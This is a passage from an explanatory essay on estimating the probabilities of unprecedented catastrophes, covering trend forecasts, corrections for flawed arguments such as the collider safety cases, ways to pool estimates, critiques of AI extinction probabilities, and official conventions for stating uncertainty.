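| Many similar trials, with or without the event | A frequency, or Laplace's rule if the event has never happened | New trials differ from old ones |
| Measurements of some of the parts | A factor product that uses them and judges the rest | Missing routes, factors that depend on one another |
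| No relevant measurements | A factor product with wide distributions | Usually nobody can tell |

The tournament results suggest starting from the trend when there is a long series, and departing from it only for a stated reason. For Cybench, the difficulty of the tasks was a poor reason, because the earlier scores already reflected it. A fall in birth rates would have been a good reason to depart from the population curve in 1975. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that the series should ideally be at least as long as the forecast period.

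A factor in a factor product can come from extrapolating a trend. To estimate the chance that people will be living on Mars by 2060, for instance, someone could extrapolate the cost of launching cargo and use judgement for whether anyone would pay for a settlement and whether it would survive. The estimator has to allow for links between these factors. Under Wright's law, launch costs fall as rockets carry more cargo, and a serious attempt to settle Mars would add a great deal of cargo. Cheap launches are therefore more likely if someone is paying for a settlement, so multiplying separate estimates of the two would give too low an answer.

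A trend forecast can also contain a hidden judgment. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The relation between cost and cargo comes from data, but the forecast also needs a growth rate for cargo, and the central scenario uses the 2010 to 2025 average of 13.3% a year. The paper describes such choices as arbitrary and includes results for other periods. Its figures imply that the cost in 2040 would be about $800 if cargo grew 8% a year and about $90 if it grew 20%.

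Sometimes the hidden judgement is about the form of the trend. *The structure of technological learning* shows that electrolyser cost forecasts with the same learning rate can differ substantially, depending on whether they assume manufacturers learn from production everywhere or mainly from production of their own type or in their own region. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, and one region's output doubles three times while the world's doubles once. Costs in that region fall by 49% if its manufacturers learn only from their own region's production, and by 20% if they learn from the world's.

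Forecasts about AI have the same weakness. Epoch AI's model of when advanced AI might arrive depends partly on how fast spending on training will grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's assumption of 34% to 91% a year with the tournament superforecasters' 6% to 11%. Over ten years, spending would grow between 19-fold and 660-fold at Epoch AI's rates, and less than threefold at the superforecasters'. Both groups could fit a smooth curve to past data, but the forecast depends on the future growth rate, which each had to judge.

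An estimator can find these hidden factors by asking what has to continue for the curve to continue, such as growth in production or spending. Any factor that nobody has measured needs its own range. The same question applies to a frequency. Twenty-four safe Shuttle flights were evidence about a 25th in similar conditions, but Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, and the cold made the seals less able to close the gap in the booster joints.

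All of this guidance comes from areas where data exist. Meng and colleagues could score only forecasts of ten years or less, and the tournament's results so far cover about three years. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and the questions about extinction will not resolve until 2100. The engineers who calculated reactor and rocket risks could test valves, pumps and engines separately, and they still missed enough that their estimates were off by a factor of two to ten. Nobody can test the parts of an unprecedented catastrophe, so an estimate of its probability could be wrong by much more.

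## Allowing for a wrong argument and combining estimates

A calculation that covers every route to an accident can still be wrong if the theory behind it is false or the arithmetic contains a mistake. This hardly matters when the calculated probability is 10%, but if it is one in a billion, the chance that the calculation is wrong is almost certainly larger. Most of the real risk may then come from the possibility of such an error.

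Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe, X, gives its probability on condition that the argument is sound. Someone deciding what to do needs the probability without that condition:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk if it does is one in a thousand. Then

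P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and practically all of it comes from the second term. If the analysts spent another year bringing their figure down to one in a trillion, the total would barely change. Checking the argument would do far more good.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but the two possibilities do not cancel, because the true risk can be at most one in a billion below a calculated figure of one in a billion and can be much further above it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a curve fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking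 this figure seriously, since a slight downward bend in the curve would make it at least a thousand times smaller. But if we thought the figure equally likely to be a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low, the average would be 1.5 in a million, 500 times the original. For a calculated probability very close to 1, the same reasoning lowers the estimate.

### How often calculations are wrong

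Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail without the others. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If the theory and the model are each 99% likely to be adequate and the calculations are 99.9% likely to be correct, the argument has about a 2% chance of a flaw.

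Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk calculations, so Ord and colleagues collected figures from other areas. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time when they give drugs. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying, and audits have found mistakes in around 88% of spreadsheets.

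These figures measure different things, and many of the errors would not have changed a conclusion. But a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Together, the figures suggest that one in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw in a long calculation.

### The safety of colliders

The main test case is a pair of machines that some people feared would destroy the Earth. One is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, which smashes heavy nuclei together. The fear was that it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into matter like itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk was below 2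 in a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The second term of the formula would then exceed the calculated limit unless the risk given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists had also misdescribed what their limits meant. Dar's team wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. A second team described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. Even Dar's limit of 2 in 100 million for RHIC's planned ten years, multiplied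 by the world's population of six billion, allows for an expected 120 deaths.

Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect in the argument from survival. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, any remaining observers would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they thank Kent and two others for spotting loopholes in the first version. According to *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the published version also contains "a fundamental error", because it infers the risk from the date when the Earth formed, which doesn't work for most of the catastrophes they discuss.

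None of these mistakes showed that RHIC was dangerous, and the second team considered the theoretical case against strangelets convincing even without any limit from astronomy. The history suggests that the chance of a flaw in such a calculation is well above one in a thousand, and that the risk is still small even if there is a flaw.

The fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European particle physics laboratory CERN started up in 2008, was that it might create microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that such black holes evaporate, while its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives the detailed analysis behind the 2008 report. Its argument has layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails.

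They first gave reasons to expect any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, then considered what would happen if it did not. A black hole made at the LHC would usually start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would make charged ones too, and these would have come to rest inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. A neutral black hole is more worrying, because one made by a cosmic ray could fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. But black holes lose charge through much the same quantum process that makes them evaporate, so if the theory of evaporation is wrong, they probably keep their charge.

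Finally, Giddings and Mangano assumed that stable, neutral black holes exist anyway. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, and the black holes' growth depends on the distance below which these dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is under 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun dies. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have left black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and the black holes would have consumed stars that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. They concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

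Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument because it fails only if every layer fails. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Layers by the same two authors, using some of the same physics, are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller.

They still thought the safety case was incomplete. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If we tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths, the second term must be below 1.5 in ten million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was.

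Part of such an argument exists. Even if the star calculation is wrong, a disaster still requires extra dimensions of the right size, enough energy to make black holes, a failure of evaporation, and some way for the black holes to lose their charge. If each of these has a 10% probability given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.01%. But the four numbers are judgements, and allowing 1,000 expected deaths is generous. If we tolerate only one expected death, the probability of disaster given a flaw in the calculation must be below 0.00015%, so 0.01% is far too high.

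CERN shut down the LHC in June 2026 after nearly 18 years, and an improved version is due in 2030 with up to ten times the luminosity, which governs how many collisions occur (Boyle, 2026, *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade*). We cannot infer from the Earth's survival whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million, because survival was almost certain either way. Researchers have to repeat the analysis for each new machine, as Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

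### When the chance of a flaw is a guess

One objection is that the formula replaces a calculated number with two invented ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

The formula is still useful because it shows which conclusions no reasonable guess would support. Suppose the chance of a flaw is anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and so is the risk given a flaw. The total then lies between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. That range is too wide to be an estimate, but all of it is above one in a billion, so a reader who accepts these limits cannot accept one in a billion as the overall risk. Lower figures are even harder to accept. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰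 for a black-hole disaster. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the overall risk can be that low only if the risk given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶, and nobody knows enough about undiscovered physics to say so.

Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take calculated risks at face value, the estimate in the first example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the calculated figure.

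The chance of a flaw is the better supported of the two guesses, because error rates in other work provide a rough frequency for it. A natural starting point for the risk given a flaw is the probability we would have assigned before seeing the argument, which depends on whether anyone has described a plausible way for the disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues use this to answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel.

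People can also overcorrect. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of one at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Someone who assigns 50% to a disaster whenever an argument against it fails makes the same mistake, because not knowing why something will not happen is poor evidence that it will.

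### Pooling two estimates

The formula is a weighted average of two probabilities, with weights that depend on how much we trust the argument. We can also take a weighted average when two methods give different answers. Suppose a factor product like Carlsmith's gives a 5% probability of catastrophe, and the frequency of comparable past events gives 0.1%. With equal weights, the average is 2.55%.

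Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds, take the square root (for two estimates) and convert back:

√(0.05/0.95 × 0.001/0.999) = 0.00726, which is a probability of 0.72%

When the estimates are close, the choice of rule makes little difference. When one is tiny, it makes an enormous difference.

| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
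|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 5% and 0.1% | 2.55% | 0.72% |
| 5% and 1 in a million | 2.5% | 0.023% |
| 5% and 1 in a billion | 2.5% | 0.0007% |

The plain average is right if exactly one of the estimates is sound and we cannot tell which. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on this ground. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and the two estimates, 5% and 0.1%, are equally likely to be the right one. The expected loss is then the average of $500 million and $10 million, or $255 million, which is 2.55% of the cost. Averaging the log odds gives 0.72%, or an expected loss of $72 million, which could lead a government to reject a $100 million precaution that was worth buying.

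The post also shows that the geometric mean can give inconsistent results. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%, while the plain average gives each outcome a third. Rescaling the three figures fixes the total, but the answer for one outcome then depends on whether anybody asked about the others.

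The geometric mean suits people who have seen much the same evidence and have each formed an overall judgement. If they all accept a new finding that doubles the odds, their pooled odds double whether they pool before or after updating, which is not true of the plain average. One commenter on the post simulated experts who look at the same unfolding evidence at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that gives extremes more weight does better. The commenter added that the geometric mean consistently beat the plain average on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Such questions rarely involve probabilities of one in a million, so this is weak evidence about how to pool estimates for catastrophes.

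Either rule can give the wrong answer, depending on the context. Another commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a far more sensible 1 in 20 million. But the same ten estimates could instead be for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. The nine may have calculated theirs from the length of the sequence, while the tenth person looked it up and found it in every variant of Covid-19. In that case, there is good reason to listen to the tenth person.

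Neither rule is right when the estimates rest on independent evidence. If two experts both start at 10% and separate findings raise each to 25%, each finding has tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Together the findings raise the odds ninefold, to 1:1, or 50%, which is higher than either expert's figure.

The plain average is usually the better way to combine the factor product's 5% with the frequency's 0.1%, because the two methods make conflicting assumptions. The frequency assumes that the future resembles the past, and the factor product assumes that a new chain of causes is at work. The weights can be unequal, so someone who trusts the frequency four times as much gets 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. If the figures came instead from two forecasters who had each studied both methods, the geometric mean would be more reasonable. In either case, an estimator should correct a tiny figure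 for the chance of a flaw before pooling it. Otherwise, a figure like one in a billion will affect the geometric mean as much as if it were known to be right.

### One chain of reasoning or many

Some people think a long calculation should not influence a decision this much. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways to decide. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess for each and accepts whatever follows from combining them, as in a factor product. In *cluster thinking*, the person looks at the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of any uncertain angle.

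Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space settlement. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each, then discounts the space charity by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of such charities. Together these discounts divide its value by 8,000, but the space charity can still come out ahead because the number of possible future people is so large. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, which the other considerations outweigh. The cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument that a cause is 100,000 times better no more weight than one that it is ten times better.

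Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one bad number can make a product of probabilities badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics by multiplying the probabilities of ten propositions, each 50 to 80% likely. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is at least 50,000 times too high. Successful forecasting systems combine several models and do not let one dominate, and a component that differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion probably contains a coding error. Karnofsky also considers people who know their judgement is impaired. A drunk man with an ingenious argument for jumping off a roof should not just lower his confidence in it to allow for being drunk, because he would choose the size of that adjustment with the same impaired judgement.

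He nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. When a chain of reasoning is explicit, other people can see which number to dispute, and it can lead to conclusions that custom and expert opinion would have suppressed. He says he at first resisted arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic, and later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had supposed. He uses sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make the final choice. The two approaches agree when a calculation is robust enough, as in much of engineering.

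Cluster thinking ends in a decision, however, and often gives no probability. That may not matter to a government choosing between two vaccines, but an insurer needs a probability to set a premium. Capping the weight of uncertain arguments also works badly for unprecedented disasters, because the record of similar cases and the pull of normality will both favour doing nothing, and neither could have contained a warning. An estimator who needs a number can borrow from Karnofsky by estimating it in several ways, weighting each result by its robustness when pooling them, and showing the separate figures beside the combined one.

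## Telling an honest estimate from a made-up one

Averaging several estimates helps only if they contain some information, and a number of critics think that estimates of untestable claims contain none.

### The case against the numbers

In *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, the novelist Michael Crichton argued that nobody can know any of the terms in the Drake equation, so people can only fill it with guesses, which he called expressions of prejudice. He concluded that the equation is meaningless because its answer can be anything from zero to billions.

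Crichton made the same charge against nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth after a nuclear war. In 1979 a research office of the US Congress had judged the processes too poorly understood to estimate the damage. Four years later Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published an estimate. Crichton paraphrased their calculation as a product of the number of warheads, their size, how easily the targets burn, how long the particles stay in the air and so on, and said that nobody could determine any of these.

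Some of Crichton's criticism goes too far. By 2003 astronomers had been finding planets around other stars for years, so at least one Drake factor was becoming measurable. He also calls the nuclear winter formula meaningless, yet he cites as an embarrassment Sagan's failed 1991 prediction that burning oil wells in Kuwait would cause a "year without a summer". The prediction could not have failed if it had been meaningless. But his complaint does apply to fl, the share of suitable planets on which life begins. An answer that spans dozens of orders of magnitude is useless for estimating how many civilisations there are, although it does refute people who claim to know that there must be many.

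Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more careful objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, but argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have no grounds for the probabilities they give. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgement. In one story, Sherlock Holmes uses a theory to put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, having worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel.

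Nobody has a theory like that for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases to estimate from, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves only judgement, and a good record at forecasting elections does not show that someone can judge extinction risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that no realistic number of scored forecasts would expose a person who habitually overstates very rare dangers.

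Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, unlike a tipster giving odds on a horse, a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it forbids companies to release AI models openly, for example, everyone who would have used the models definitely loses something, and a bare "10%" gives them no reason to accept that loss. The number may also convey little. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved the word for a figure about a thousand times lower.

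titotal explains why the figures vary so widely. Someone who has no idea of the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so. No such limits apply to the chance of extinction, and when a survey asked AI experts about the next five years, their answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Agreement can mislead as well. If a well-known thinker puts a newly discovered danger at 5%, others will start from 5% and adjust a little, and soon the figure looks like a consensus. Had the same person said 0.1%, the consensus might have formed there.

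The economists Knight and Keynes each gave a reason for not estimating some probabilities at all. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure by grouping similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to group. He thought most important business decisions involved uncertainty. Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of things like a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. He concluded, "We simply do not know," a line that Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

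### How well the replies work

One objection to where Knight and Keynes drew the line is that whether an event is unique depends on the reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention this view in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. When Greece nearly left the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it, but countries had often withdrawn from treaties and negotiations had often failed. Uniqueness is therefore a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but they consider extinction by AI much more unique than any currency crisis.

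A second answer is that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge how likely something is when they make a decision. Friedman and colleagues point out that nobody can support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify it. Suppose that a $1 billion precaution would reliably prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that weighs only money and rejects the precaution is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Keynes himself granted that people have to act, and that they then behave as though they had made a calculation. This is a good reply to him, but it doesn't answer the political argument, because a government may have reasons other than cost for leaving people alone.

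The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended rough numbers in a 2013 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". His main example is a woman with a positive mammogram. In the usual version of the problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that the woman has about an 80% chance of cancer, but the correct answer is 7.8%. If a doctor forgot the 1% and made up a figure of 3%, Bayes' rule would give 20%, and a made-up figure of 0.3% would give 2.4%. Both are much closer to the correct answer than 80%.

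The calculation works well here because researchers have measured how accurate the test is, and the doctor's intuition goes wrong mainly in combining that measurement with the rarity of the disease. Alexander himself says a made-up number helps only if its error is smaller than the error in the intuition it replaces. A factor product for the number of civilisations in the galaxy may not meet this condition, since guesses at fl can be wrong by any amount. He also concedes that someone who trusts calculations too much could give everything they own to a cult that promises a vast reward with a tiny probability. A commenter suggested being wary of any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below 1 in 10,000, a rule that would cover many estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

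Stating estimates as numbers also makes contradictions easier to find. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will black out the United States for a day, and says such an attack would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures cannot all be right, because the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe is already 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. If he had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have found the mistake. This check works even for claims that nobody can test, but it doesn't show which figure to change.

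A number also lets readers hold a forecaster to account, because they can score it once the outcome is known, whereas a forecaster who wrote "probably" can always say that the less likely thing happened. In December 2021, a *Foreign Policy* article said that Moscow probably would not move on Ukraine, while forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. The Metaculus forecasters raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

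Nobody will ever be able to score forecasts of extinction, however. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer milestones in AI, where a record can build up, but these can be uninformative. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence as performance in graduate exams, which they thought was of very little use to policymakers.

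A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty undermines low estimates as much as high ones. The essay concludes that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a probability judgement and, by the essay's own standard, needs past cases or a theory to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others, so advocates of restriction must justify their high estimates and opponents need not justify low ones. That is a reasonable rule for deciding when a government may use its power, but it doesn't support a belief that the risk is small.

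### Giving an interval instead

Someone who thinks a single number would be too precise can give a range. In its strict form, this is an *interval-valued probability*, meaning the person's degree of belief is the whole interval, with no value in it more probable than another. This differs from a distribution over possible values, because anyone can average a distribution into one probability for a single event.

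The philosopher Adam Elga argued against interval probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He considers a case that seems to favor them, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Saying the next object has exactly a 54% chance of being toothpaste seems absurd, and "between 10% and 80%" seems much more reasonable.

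Suppose someone who holds that interval is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both wins $5 whether or not the claim is true. If p is the probability of the claim, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second 25p − 10. Across the interval, the first is worth anything from −$5 to +$12.50, and the second anything from −$7.50 to +$10. Neither is clearly good, so the person may turn down both and miss out on a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would not turn down both, because the two values add up to $5 for every p, so at least one of them must be positive.

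Defenders of intervals answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, or would remember refusing the first and so accept the second. Elga objects that the second bet offers the same prospects whether or not there was an earlier one, so refusing the first should not change whether the second is worth taking. Another fix is to always act on the middle of the interval, but anyone who does this is choosing as if they had a single probability.

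Elga's argument is about how to choose, and an interval can still be useful for describing the evidence. Most people would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin that had landed heads about half the time in thousands of tosses and for a coin that might have any bias. After ten heads in a row, they should stay close to 50% for the first coin, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or 92%, for the second. A commenter on Slate Star Codex, drawing on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, observed that people usually signal this difference by giving a number in the first case and saying something like "rather unlikely" in the second. If people always used numbers, they would lose this signal unless they also gave a range.

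A range on its own is not enough to act on. A risk "between 0.1% and 10%" averages about 5% if every value is equally likely and about 2% if the distribution is log-uniform. An estimator who gives both the range and a single figure for decisions avoids Elga's problem and still shows how little evidence supports the figure.

### What rounding throws away

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Friedman and colleagues use the story to introduce a test of whether precise figures based on judgement alone add anything to such phrases.

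Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the wider category it fell into and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three equal categories, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, so larger figures mean a greater loss of accuracy.

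| Forecasters | Seven terms used by US intelligence | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |

Rounding nearly always made forecasts less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most, partly because their scores were very low to begin with, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives 1% to an event that does not happen scores 0.0001, and rounding that forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625. Rounding to seven well-chosen terms reduced accuracy only slightly for all forecasters. The ability to use fine distinctions had little to do with education or numeracy, and an hour's training in probability improved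 it.

The results for very low and very high probabilities are mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to give early warning of mass killings, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published figures support this for superforecasters but not for forecasters as a whole. When forecasts below 14% or above 86% were rounded to seven equal categories, superforecasters scored 32% worse at the median, while the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%.

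The study is good evidence that a judged number contains more information than a phrase. But its questions closed on average 76 days after the forecast, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so people were mostly choosing between numbers such as 20% and 25%. The study has no data on whether anyone can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 3% chance.

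### Official rules

Two institutions that must report uncertain judgements to governments have written rules for doing so. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follows guidance from 2010, which it kept for its sixth and latest full assessment. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separate two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. *Likelihood* is a probability, expressed in fixed terms such as "likely" for 66% or more and "very unlikely" for 10% or less. What authors may say depends on what they know:

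| What is known about a quantity | What authors should state |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | How much evidence there is and how far experts agree, with no level of confidence |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the assumptions |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible |
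| The probability of an event | The likelihood, if confidence in it is high |
| A whole distribution | The distribution, if confidence in it is high |

Under the guidance, authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. When one finding depends on another, they should consider judging the two separately, so that a reader can learn that an effect is nearly certain if its cause occurs, even though the cause itself is doubtful. They must also describe the evidence and reasoning behind each judgement, which the guidance calls a traceable account.

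Under these rules nobody could publish a value for fl, but the rules are hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) reports that critics found authors had used the terms inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

American intelligence agencies follow the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) through "roughly even chance" (45 to 55%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). They may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. With a tested coin, for example, the likelihood of heads is only 50%, but confidence in that figure is very high.

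Readers often confuse likelihood with confidence. A research note from the National Intelligence University reports that senior officials were confused when one sentence contained both. Agencies had also defined confidence differently. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also counted the assumptions or considered the possibility of deception. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, whose key judgements contained none of the likelihood terms. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written or edited used the official scale.

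The two sets of rules give opposite advice when evidence is thin. Under the IPCC's rules, writers should hold back the number. American analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but they must state the assumptions it rests on and name *indicators*, meaning developments that would change it. An estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe should draw on both by giving a number, because somebody has to decide what to do, and stating separately that confidence in it is low.

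Neither vocabulary is much use for such a catastrophe. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%, and the American scale stops at 1%. A danger with a 1 in 200 chance would therefore get the same words as one with a 1 in 200 million chance, although a government should treat them very differently.

### Checking an estimate

The criticisms, the replies and the official rules suggest six questions to put to any estimate:

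1. Which inputs did somebody measure, and which did somebody judge? titotal asks people who use made-up numbers to keep track of this. Otherwise a reader who hears that a computer has a 5% chance of failing each month may suppose that the figure comes from a technical manual.
2. What is the range for each judged input? The participants at Green Bank gave none for fl.
3. Which factor does the answer depend on most? In the Drake equation it is fl.
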